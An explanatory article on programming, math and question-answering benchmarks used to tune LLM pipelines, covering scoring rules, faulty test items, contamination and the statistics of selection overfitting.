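# Code, Math and Question-Answering Benchmarks as Tuning Targets for LLM Pipelines: What They Measure and How Overfitting Shows Up

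## The benchmarks and how pipelines are tuned on them

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. One problem together with its scoring rule is a benchmark item. Between 2018 and 2021, research groups released several benchmarks for programming, mathematics and question answering so that models could be compared. When two models attempt the same items, the one with more correct answers is, roughly, better at that kind of task.

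The same collections are now also used to tune pipelines. People rarely use a language model on its own. They build a pipeline around it from instructions, several calls in sequence, tools such as a search engine, and the code that connects these. The model inside the pipeline is called the base model. Finding a good pipeline by hand takes a lot of trial and error, and researchers increasingly leave that work to programs called optimisers. An optimiser writes new versions of the pipeline, runs them on benchmark items and keeps the one that scores best. A higher score may mean that the pipeline is better, or only that it happens to suit those items.

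### The suites

HumanEval came out of OpenAI in July 2021. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, a model that they had trained on public code from the hosting site GitHub. An item consists of the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and unit tests (small checks that run the function on known inputs) decide whether it works. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to so many existing exercises. An invented item in the same style:

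```python
def longest_run(values: list) -> int:
    """Return the length of the longest stretch of equal neighbours.
    >>> longest_run([4, 4, 7, 7, 7, 2])
    3
    """
```

The tests for it might check that `longest_run([5])` returns 1 and `longest_run([1, 2, 2, 1])` returns 2.

A month later, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge wrote the problems, each with a task description of about one sentence, a solution and three tests. The prompt includes the tests, so the model can see what its program has to satisfy. *Dr. Boot* (2025) contrasts this with APPS, another coding benchmark, where the tests are hidden.

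*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of math word problems that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. Here is an invented example: "A ferry makes 6 crossings a day with 45 passengers on each. A third of the passengers are children, who pay $2. Adults pay $5. How much does the ferry collect in a day?" The answer is $1,080, and only that final number counts towards the score.

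MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, drew its problems from decades of American high-school contests. One of those contests, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), has since become a separate benchmark. The exam, organised by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), gives entrants three hours for 15 questions, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two versions a year, which together provide 30 questions. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses the exams of 6 and 12 February 2025, partly because they are recent. A model whose training data ends before those dates cannot have seen the problems, but a model with later training data may have.

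Both question-answering suites draw on Wikipedia. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers two related paragraphs and asked them to write questions that need both. For example, to find out when the singer of Radiohead was born, a reader must first identify the singer as Thom Yorke and then look up his birthday. For *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a single paragraph, and accepted only those that a reading system of the time got wrong.

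| Suite | Made by | Items | Published splits | Form of an item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Chen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2021 | 164 | none | function header and description | unit tests, 7.7 per item on average |
| MBPP | Austin and colleagues, Google Research, 2021 | 974 | 10 for prompts, 374 fine-tuning, 90 validation, 500 test | short task with three tests | the three tests |
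| GSM8K | Cobbe and colleagues, OpenAI, 2021 | about 8,500 | about 7,500 training, 1,000 test | word problem of 2 to 8 steps | final number |
| MATH | Hendrycks and colleagues, UC Berkeley, 2021 | 12,500 | 7,500 training, 5,000 test | contest problem | exact match on the final answer |
| AIME | MAA, yearly since 1983 | 30 a year | none | contest problem | whole number from 0 to 999 |
| HotpotQA | Yang and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and others, 2018 | 112,779 | 90,564 training, 7,405 dev, two hidden test sets of 7,405 | question over several paragraphs | exact match and F1 |
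| DROP | Dua and colleagues, Allen Institute for AI and others, 2019 | 96,567 | 77,409 training, 9,536 dev, 9,622 hidden test | paragraph and question | exact match and F1 |

Most of these suites were hard when they appeared. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the models they tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and extrapolated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Models improved much faster than that. Without a pipeline, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 87.0% of the HumanEval items and 92.7% of the GSM8K items tested in *AFLOW* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024). An optimiser that starts from these scores has little room to improve them, and on a suite as small as HumanEval its whole gain may be a handful of problems.

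### How the scores work

A language model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a coding score has to state how many attempts it allows. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Pass@1 is the share that a single submitted program solves. (A pipeline may write ten drafts internally and submit one. That is still pass@1.)

Sampling exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore sample a larger number n, 200 in their experiments, count the c programs that pass, and compute for each problem

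1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all failures, so one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one works. The average over all problems is pass@k.

With n = 10 samples, of which c = 3 are correct, the fraction for k = 1 is 7/10 and the estimate is 0.30. For k = 5, there are 21 ways to pick five of the seven failures and 252 ways to pick any five of the ten samples, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Treating 0.30 as the success rate and computing 1 − 0.7^5 gives 0.83, and this shortcut is too low on average. Scores also depend heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem, and Chen and colleagues got 70.2% with 100.

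The question-answering suites use two other rules. Exact match gives full credit to an answer that equals the reference answer after light clean-up, such as dropping articles, and no credit to anything else. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). If the reference is "Danube" and the model answers "river Danube", exact match is 0, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Many of DROP's answers are numbers, so it also sets F1 to zero when the numbers differ, even if other words match.

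### The tuning loop

Most optimisers follow the same cycle, though they differ a lot in detail. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that rewrites prompts, and its HotpotQA experiment shows each step.

1. A person writes a seed pipeline. For the step that composes the second search query, the seed instruction was little more than a list of the input and output fields.
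2. The optimiser proposes a change. GEPA runs the current candidate on a few items and hands the record of the run, with the scores and any error messages, to a language model, which writes a new instruction.
3. The new candidate gets a score. GEPA first runs it on the same few items. If the score has not risen, the candidate goes no further. If it has, GEPA runs it on a larger validation set.
4. The optimiser selects what to build on. Always taking the top scorer tends to get stuck, so GEPA picks at random among candidates that are the best so far on at least one validation item.
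5. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, it took 6,871 runs of the pipeline.
6. The optimiser returns the candidate with the highest average validation score, and the researchers run that one on test items which played no part in the search.

In this case the test score rose from 42.33 to 62.33. A finished instruction for the same query-writing step, tuned with GPT-4.1 Mini, fills most of a page. Much of it is general advice about finding the missing link between documents, but it also includes a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which seems to come from one particular question.

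Tuned prompts can score lower than the untuned pipeline on the final test. On AIME 2025, again with Qwen3 8B, prompts from an older optimiser, MIPROv2, scored 20.00, against 27.33 for the untuned pipeline. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems, which is too small to conclude much from.

### What an optimiser may change

GEPA changes only instructions, but these can have a large effect on a score. Agrawal and colleagues also ran their optimiser in reverse, on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, to find wording that makes a model fail without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt, which mixed a few irrelevant facts about honey and dolphins into the request, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of the failed answers ended with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number, so the model had presumably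 not got worse at mathematics.

Pipelines can also be tuned by choosing the worked examples in the prompt. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) presents a programming framework whose optimisers run a pipeline on training questions, keep the runs that end in a correct answer, and add some of those runs to the prompt as demonstrations. A random search then looks for the set of demonstrations with the best validation score. On the GSM8K test set, this raised the score of a bare one-step program on GPT-3.5 from 25.2% to 61.7%. Khattab and colleagues read the winning prompts and found that the optimiser had, without being told to, chosen demonstrations that led the model to write out its reasoning in the space meant for the answer. The scoring rule permits this because it uses only the final number.

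DSPy can also adjust the base model's weights. In one experiment, it trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) on the successful runs of a larger pipeline. Most tuning leaves the weights unchanged, partly because the owners of the strongest models often do not let outsiders change them.

The widest option lets the optimiser rewrite the workflow's code, which determines how many calls the pipeline makes, in what order, and what happens to the outputs. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes ADAS, in which a language model programs whole new agents. AFlow (Zhang et al.) searches over workflow code and prompts together.

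### Why small, automatically scored suites suit the loop

A search may have to score dozens of candidates. Khattab and colleagues describe a typical search as 10 to 20 trials over 150 to 300 validation examples, a few thousand runs in all, which finish in minutes or tens of minutes. This speed is possible because the problems are short and independent, so they can run in parallel, and a script marks the answers. When a program crashes, the optimiser can also use the error message.

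On long tasks such as terminal work, getting one reliable score takes a lot of resources. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) test language models as optimisers on such tasks in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, and allow only four full passes over the validation items. They argue that an optimiser under such limits has to reason from the evidence it has, whereas when scoring takes few resources, it can try many candidates and keep the winner without understanding why it won. The small suites encourage the second approach.

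### Development, validation and test sets

Ursekar and colleagues define the development, validation and test sets by what the optimiser can access. On the development set, it has full access to the problems, the result on each one and the record of each run, which it uses to work out what to change. On the validation set, it gets only an overall score, which it uses to choose between candidates. It has no access to the test set until it has named its final candidate. HarnessOpt-Bench keeps the test items on a separate server, so this restriction does not depend on the optimiser following instructions.

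Other papers use these terms differently. The "development set" in Khattab and colleagues' GSM8K study is a validation set in the sense used here, because its scores decide which demonstrations are kept. For HotpotQA, they used the published "dev" split as their test set. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) explains that HotpotQA's real test sets are hidden and that researchers can get a score on them only by submitting a model to the leaderboard. HumanEval has no splits, so anyone who tunes on it has to divide its 164 problems themselves. Zhang and colleagues put a fifth of them, about 33, into validation, so each problem changes the validation score by about three percentage points. Their optimiser also reads logs of predicted and expected answers from its validation runs, so the same set serves as both development and validation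 set.

The validation-test gap is the gain on the validation set minus the gain on the test set. The bare GSM8K program above gained 40.7 points on the 300 validation items, rising from 24.0% to 64.7%, and 36.5 points on the test set, so its gap is 4.2 points. With only 300 validation items, a gap of that size could be chance, and most of the improvement carried over to the test set.

### Three ways a reported gain can mislead

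Selection overfitting is score inflation that arises because the optimiser chose a candidate for its score on particular items. Suppose an optimiser writes 60 versions of a prompt and tries each on 30 validation problems. The seed prompt solves 17. None of the 60 is actually better, but their scores vary by a few problems by chance. The optimiser keeps the highest-scoring version, which solves 21, for an apparent gain of 13 points. On 300 test problems, the seed and the chosen version both solve 57%. An untouched test set reveals the inflation because the luck does not carry over to new items, and in this example the gap between the validation and test scores equals the entire apparent gain.

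Contamination means that the base model's training data included benchmark items or close copies of them. If half the problems in a contest were posted with solutions on a web forum, and the forum was in the training data, an optimiser might find the instruction "first check whether you already know this problem". Accuracy might then rise from 60% to 80% on the leaked half and stay at 50% on the other half, raising the overall score by 10 points. If the validation and test sets contain the same proportion of leaked problems, both show this 10-point gain, with no gap between them. Only problems that the model cannot have seen would show that the pipeline is no better at solving new problems. Contamination can also raise the scores of the seed pipeline and the tuned pipeline equally, in which case both scores are too high but the difference between them is valid.

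Benchmark-specific fit is a gain that holds on unseen items of the same benchmark but not on other tasks of the same kind. Suppose nearly every answer in a question-answering suite is a name of two or three words. The optimiser adds an instruction to reply with only the name, and F1 rises by 9 points on both the validation and test sets. Neither leakage nor luck explains the gain. On another suite with equally difficult questions, whose answers are dates and short explanations, the tuned pipeline does no better than the seed. The tuned pipeline is still an improvement for someone who needs short names, but a paper would be wrong to present the 9 points as better reasoning across documents. However carefully the researchers guarded the test set, it cannot expose this error, because its answers are also short names.

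## What a correct answer on these benchmarks shows

The scoring rules can misjudge an answer. Unit tests in the coding suites may miss a bug, and reference answers in the other benchmarks may be wrong or may be only one of several good answers. Several research groups have checked the items for such faults. Their findings matter for tuning because an optimiser works from the score, which counts a point gained on a faulty item the same as any other.

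### Programs that pass without being correct

HumanEval tests each program on very few inputs. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, counted a median of seven tests per problem, and one problem has a single test. They give an example of a wrong program that gets through. Task 58 asks for the distinct elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's answer, simplified here, was:

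```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line of the body already produces the right answer. The second line converts the sorted list to a set, which has no guaranteed order in Python, and then back to a list.

| Input lists | Correct result | Program's result |
|---|---|---|
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
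| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The first two rows are HumanEval tests. The third comes from the extended tests, and the *EvalPlus Poster* shows the scrambled output. Standard Python stores a small set of whole numbers in eight slots, chosen by each number's remainder after division by eight, and lists them in slot order. So 2, 3 and 4 come out in order, but 8 goes in slot 0 and comes out first. HumanEval's tests happen to use lists where the mistake doesn't change the output.

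Liu and colleagues built a tool, EvalPlus, to generate more tests. It prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution to each problem to get about 30 difficult inputs. It then alters these mechanically, for example by adding one to a number or repeating an element of a list, until it has about a thousand more. Each submitted program runs on all the inputs, and EvalPlus compares its outputs with those of the reference solution. Some altered inputs would break a problem's assumptions, so the team wrote input conditions for 83 of the 164 problems and discarded inputs that violated them. The result, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per problem on average.

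GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on HumanEval's original tests to 76.2% on the extended tests, HumanEval+. The number of problems it solved dropped from 145 to 125, so about one in seven of its programs that HumanEval had accepted was wrong. ChatGPT fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Liu and colleagues also report that the new tests changed some rankings, but this finding is less certain. When each model was judged on its single most likely program, WizardCoder-CodeLlama, an open model, tied with ChatGPT on the original tests and beat it by two problems on HumanEval+. When the team sampled many programs per problem, ChatGPT was eight points ahead on HumanEval+.

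Stronger tests need not take much longer to run. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on a reduced version of HumanEval+ with about 16 well-chosen tests per problem, close to its 76.2% on the full suite.

MBPP has three tests per problem, which *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues, 2025) calls rather trivial. A pipeline that runs these visible tests and retries until they pass could produce a program that handles those three inputs and little else. The EvalPlus team's MBPP+ has 35 times as many tests as the original, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024).

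*How Should We Build A Benchmark?* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 coding benchmarks and found that the developers of only 8.7% had considered coverage, meaning how much of a program's code the tests run. About 70% of the benchmarks had gone through no quality check, and later benchmarks often reuse the data of earlier ones.

### Problems that contradict their own tests

Because EvalPlus compares programs with the reference solutions, Liu and colleagues had to check those too. They found defects in 18 of the 164 solutions, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The solution to task 124, which checks whether a date is valid, rejects day 31 in every month, including 31 December 1999, because it has a condition of the form "A and B or C", which Python evaluates as "(A and B) or C". No original test exposes the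 bug, so a correct program still passes. A defective reference solution therefore does not necessarily make an item unfair, but it does harm when used to generate new tests, which is why the team rewrote all the solutions for HumanEval+.

Users have reported other mismatches in HumanEval, but not all of the reports are right. One user claims that correct programs fail task 161 because it asks for a function named `solve` while its tests call one named `candidate`. The same user claims that the tests never run because nothing calls `check`, the function that contains them. However, the scoring code in OpenAI's *human-eval* repository (also readable on Hugging Face) joins the prompt, the model's code and the tests into one program, then adds a last line that calls `check` with the required function. For task 161, that line is `check(solve)`. Inside `check`, `candidate` is just the local name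 for the function it receives, so the task works as intended.

The complaint about task 75 is justified. The description asks for a function that decides whether a number below 100 is the product of three primes, but the tests use larger numbers, as augustfr pointed out in *HumanEval/75*. A program that looks the number up in a list of all such products below 100 therefore fails, even though it does what the description asks. Task 47 has a wrong example in its prompt, which gives the median of -10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20 as 15 instead of 8. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/human-eval issues and pull requests* also lists complaints about tasks 67, 95, 145 and 163, and a proposed set of corrections that had by then been open for more than a year.

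Koohestani and colleagues corrected the errors they found in HumanEval and released the result as HumanEvalNext. Ten open models scored on average 31% lower on the new version than on the original. The new version is also deliberately harder, so the drop does not measure the effect of the errors alone.

### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

Mathematics and question-answering items have no tests, but their questions and reference answers can still be faulty. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) drew random samples from fifteen older benchmarks and gave each question to several leading models. A person inspected every question that at least one model answered differently from the reference. The team corrected wrong labels, removed badly written questions, and called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks. One of the GSM8K questions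 they removed gives the number of cow stalls first as ten and later as twenty.

| Suite | Items sampled | Removed | Relabelled | Share of model errors due to faulty items | GPT-4o mini's errors on the cleaned items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% | 6 of 274 |
| HotpotQA | 250 | 66 | 6 | 91% | 4 of 184 |
| DROP | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% | 13 of 209 |

The counts of bad items in GSM8K come to 9% of the sample, although Vendrow and colleagues' introduction gives 5%. Both figures are lower bounds, because the method misses any bad item on which every model agreed with the reference answer. The audit did not cover MATH.

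Most of the problems in HotpotQA and DROP come from open-ended questions, which have too many acceptable answers to list. A person could easily answer many of these questions, but a script that compares each answer with a single reference will reject some good answers.

The last column of the table shows that GPT-4o mini got about 2% of the cleaned GSM8K items wrong. In the workflow-search experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the same model without a pipeline failed 7.3% of the GSM8K items. The comparison is rough because the prompts and samples differ, but it suggests that more than half of the gain apparently available to an optimiser on GSM8K has nothing to do with reasoning errors.

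### Right answers in the wrong form

A correct answer can score badly because of its wording, even when the question and the reference are sound. If the reference is "1954" and the model replies "He was born in 1954", exact match is 0 and F1 is only 0.33. An instruction to give only the year raises both scores to 1, although the original answer was already correct. If a fifth of the answers in a suite have this form, the instruction adds about 13 points of F1. Vendrow and colleagues found a similar problem with numbers, where a model wrote "five" and the reference had "5". They used a language model to settle such cases before counting errors.

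Correct code can also fail because of extra text or characters in the reply. HumanEval's scoring script runs whatever text it receives, so a reply that opens with "Here is the function" causes a syntax error. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, therefore uses a HumanEval prompt that asks for only the code. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes models that wrote otherwise correct programs containing stray Unicode characters that Python could not read. The evaluators removed these characters before running the tests because the programs would otherwise have counted as failures.

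In MBPP, the form of the answer includes the types of a function's inputs and outputs. One task asks for a function that finds lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Its tests accept only a function that returns the text "Found a match!" or "Not matched!", and nobody could guess that wording from the description. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues measured how much this matters in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language* (2024). They gave models the descriptions without the tests and wrote alternative sets of tests that accept other reasonable forms, such as a true-or-false value or a list of the matches. A problem counted as solved if any of 25 attempts passed.

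GPT-4o solved 62.9% of the problems under the original tests and 78.5% when programs that took or returned their data in a different form could also pass. Differences in form therefore accounted for about 16 points of the original shortfall. Clearer descriptions raised the score to 88.2%. When the prompt includes the tests, as it usually does for MBPP, the model can get the expected form from them, so mismatched forms should cause far fewer failures.

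### How an optimiser gains from these flaws

An optimiser makes little lasting gain from a flaw that affects only one item. Suppose the reference answer to a validation question is wrong and one candidate prompt happens to produce the same wrong number. That candidate gets a point, but matching the error will not help it on other questions, so the gain disappears on the test set.

Format conventions are different because they apply across the whole benchmark. If MBPP's tests require a list and the model returns a tuple, an optimiser that reads its failed runs can add that requirement to the prompt. The resulting gain is benchmark-specific fit. It holds on the test set and would appear again if someone repeated the experiment, but the model reasons no better than before.

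Weak tests can also hide an improvement. GPT-4 submitted 20 programs that passed HumanEval's tests but failed the extended ones. If a new instruction led the model to correct all 20, the HumanEval score would not change, even though 12% of all the programs had gone from wrong to right. An optimiser that selects instructions by that score might well discard this one in favour of one that gained a single point by luck.

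### How much room is left

Recent models score close to 100% on HumanEval, according to Koohestani and colleagues. A pipeline at 95% fails about eight of the 164 problems, each worth 0.6 percentage points. The audits do not show how many of those eight are faulty. They found 18 defective reference solutions, but a correct program can often pass despite the defect, as the date problem shows. On GSM8K, faulty items caused about half of the models' errors. If HumanEval were similar, about four of the eight problems would be impossible or unfair, which would leave about four valid ones for an optimiser to solve.

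GSM8K is in much the same position. By early 2025, the leading models scored around 95%, and some developers had stopped reporting it. Vendrow and colleagues found that the share of bad items was higher than those models' reported error rate. The best score on MATH was once under 7%, and they put it above 90%. A small gain on any of these suites with a strong base model therefore needs to be checked against the individual items behind it.

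Models with high scores can still make mistakes on simple problems. On the 274 cleaned GSM8K items, OpenAI's o1 at its high setting made two errors and Mistral Small made 19. A cleaned set can separate those two models clearly, while scores on the original set reflect both the models' mistakes and errors in the benchmark.

The suites are more informative for small or cheap base models. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* reports a HumanEval score of 46.3% for its largest model and 37.8% for CodeLlama-13B, another open model. A score of 46.3% leaves 88 problems unsolved. Even if all 18 problems with defective reference solutions were unfair, at least 70 of these would be fair, enough for a better prompt or workflow to show an effect.

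Researchers still used HumanEval for such comparisons in 2026. *Benchmarking EngGPT2* applies it to small open models. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it to compare six ways of arranging calls to a model, because it gives every arrangement the same specifications and tests. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares prompt variants on HumanEval+, whose stronger tests make it the better choice for measuring correctness.

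### What the suites leave out, and whether newer ones do better

Each problem in HumanEval and MBPP requires one short function. A high score shows that a pipeline can turn a clear description into a few lines of Python. It is little evidence that the pipeline can find the right place for a change in a large codebase or keep a task on course for hours. Even for small programs, Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *LiveCodeBench* that the two suites test only the writing of code. They added tasks in which a model repairs a program or predicts its output, and found that closed models' lead over open ones grew on some of them. GSM8K, MATH and AIME check only the final answer, so a correct guess scores as well as a sound argument, and they cannot score an open-ended proof.

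Newer coding benchmarks, such as SWE-bench and its successors, use larger tasks taken from real changes in the history of software projects. The model gets the codebase and a description of the change, and its edit must pass the tests for the new behaviour without breaking the existing ones. These tasks are closer to ordinary programming work, but audits have found faults in them that were already known from older benchmarks.

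In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, citing leaked solutions and faulty tasks. OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that its GPT-5.2 model repeatedly failed and found flaws in 59.4% of them, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026). That share applies only to these 138 tasks, where flaws are likely to be common because the model kept failing them.

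OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent and researcher review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

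The faults resemble those in the older suites. Some tests require details that the description doesn't mention, as in MBPP. Others check too little, as in HumanEval, so an incomplete change passes. The engineers chose this second fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%, so the agents may be worse at noticing tests that are too easy to pass.

Models went from solving 23.3% of SWE-Bench Pro to 80.3% in eight months. That leaves only about 144 tasks unsolved, which is fewer than either count of broken tasks. Even if every unsolved task were broken, at least 56 broken tasks would count as solved. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. It now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for evaluation, because the tests in a software project usually check one particular change and may reject other correct ways of making it.

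## Why choosing the best of many candidates inflates its score

A pipeline's benchmark score depends partly on luck, even if every item is sound, because the benchmark has a limited number of items and another set of the same size and kind would give a somewhat different score. When an optimiser selects on such scores, the resulting selection overfitting is a case of what statisticians call the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the lot was worth.

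### The error in a single score

Treat each item as an independent draw from a large pool of similar items, and let p be the share of the pool that the pipeline would solve. An item adds 1 to the count with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n items divides the variance by n. The standard deviation of the average, known as the standard error, is therefore

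√(p(1 − p) / n)

About two thirds of scores fall within one standard error of the true accuracy, and about 95% within two. For a pipeline with a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 3.9 points on HumanEval's 164 problems and 8.7 points on the roughly 33 of them that AFlow used for validation.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this error into two parts. Data noise comes from which questions are in the set, and prediction noise comes from the different answers a model gives when it tries the same question again. Averaging several runs of the benchmark reduces only the prediction noise, so close agreement between runs is not evidence that the score would hold on other questions.

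A comparison between two pipelines contains the errors of both. If each runs on its own set of 164 problems and solves about half, the scores must differ by 11 points before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. Running both on the same problems helps, because a hard problem tends to be hard for both:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance term is large when the pipelines succeed and fail on the same items. Wang estimates that comparing typical models item by item lowers the threshold on HumanEval to 8 points, and that also averaging many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers report these item-level differences with their standard errors. A gain of five HumanEval problems is 3 points, which is too small to confirm with a single run of each pipeline.

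### The best of twenty equal candidates

Suppose an optimiser writes 20 candidates, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and scores each on 123 items, three quarters of HumanEval. The standard error of each score is √(0.25/123), or about 4.5 points. With this many items, the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, so each is 50 plus 4.5 times a standard normal number (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The winner's score is 50 plus 4.5 times the largest of 20 such numbers.

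If Φ(z) is the probability that one standard normal number is below z, the probability that K independent ones are all below z is Φ(z)^K. For K = 20, this equals one half at z = 1.82, so the largest number is above 1.82 half the time, and its mean is about 1.87. The winner's expected score is therefore 50 + 1.87 × 4.5, or about 58.4%, which is 8.4 points above the true accuracy shared by all 20 candidates. If the seed pipeline is just as accurate, a report based on these scores will show an average gain of 8.4 points even though accuracy has not improved.

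The same calculation for other sizes, again with a true accuracy of 50%, gives these values for the excess in percentage points:

| Items | Best of 4 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 9.0 | 16.3 | 21.8 |
| 123 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 11.3 |
| 500 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The inflation depends more on the number of benchmark items than on the number of candidates. Quadrupling the number of items halves it, while going from 20 candidates to 100 raises it by only about a third.

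### Errors that candidates share

The table assumes the candidates' errors are independent. In practice, an optimiser scores all the candidates on the same items, and the candidates are often rewrites of one prompt for one base model. If the 123 items happen to be easy, every score rises and no candidate gains an advantage.

Each candidate's error therefore has a part shared with the other candidates and a part of its own. When the correlation between the candidates' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of a candidate's own part is √(1 − ρ) times the standard error. Only this part affects which candidate wins, and the shared part averages out to zero over possible sets of items, so the expected excess is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors. With a correlation of 0.75, the factor is √0.25 = 0.5, and the expected excess falls from 8.4 points to 4.2.

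Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this overlap in experiments where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Between 40% and 56% of the variance of the error in measured gains was common to all the rewrites in a round. By the formula above, that shrinks the excess by roughly a quarter to a third. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that similarity between models also keeps test sets for image classifiers usable for longer.

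### Candidates that really differ

Real candidates are rarely all equally accurate, so selecting the highest scorer finds some true improvement as well as luck. The share of the winner's lead that is real depends on the spread of the candidates' true accuracies, s, compared with the spread of their own measurement errors, e. In Hu and Tang's model, the winner's true lead over the average candidate is on average s²/(s² + e²) times its measured lead.

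With s = 3 points and e = 4.5 points, the fraction is 0.31. The best of 20 candidates then scores about 10.1 points above the average candidate but is only 3.1 points better. Without noise, the optimiser would have picked a candidate 5.6 points better than average, so noise also makes it worse at choosing.

Even a single candidate's score can be inflated if the optimiser keeps the candidate only when it looks better than the current prompt. Suppose a rewrite is truly 4.5 points worse than the current prompt, and the error in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The rewrite will look better about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will look 2.4 points better on average.

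Hu and Tang compared their model's predictions with 72 changes that their loops accepted in the first round. When the loops chose changes using 16 items, the accepted changes looked 9.1 points better on average than they were on 600 held-out items, and the model had predicted 9.0. The average overstatement was 3.2 points with 64 items, compared with a prediction of 3.8, and 0.1 points with 256 items, compared with a prediction of 1.3. The predicted averages fit the measured ones well, but the model was sometimes several points off on individual tasks.

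### Scores near 100%

The normal approximation fails when nearly every answer is right. For 20 candidates that each have a true accuracy of 95%, tested on 33 validation problems, the formula gives the winner an impossible expected score of 102%. Each candidate has an 18% chance of solving all 33 problems, so if their errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one will. The winner's score therefore exceeds its true accuracy by just under 5 points on average. Several candidates usually tie at 100%, and the optimiser cannot use their scores to choose between them.

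The same problem affects error bars. A pipeline that solves 30 of 30 problems has an estimated standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For 30 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from about 89% to 100%.

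### Why an untouched test set is free of the excess

In all these examples, only the validation score is inflated. If the optimiser selects one candidate and the researchers score it once on test items that played no part in the search, that score is right on average, whether the search tried 20 candidates or 20,000.

The score on held-out test problems can still be far off in a particular case. If 123 HumanEval problems are used for validation, 41 remain for testing, and the standard error on those is 7.8 points at 50% accuracy, which is too large to confirm the result of the search. Moving problems from validation to testing would reduce that error, but with a suite this small, the search would then select mostly on luck.

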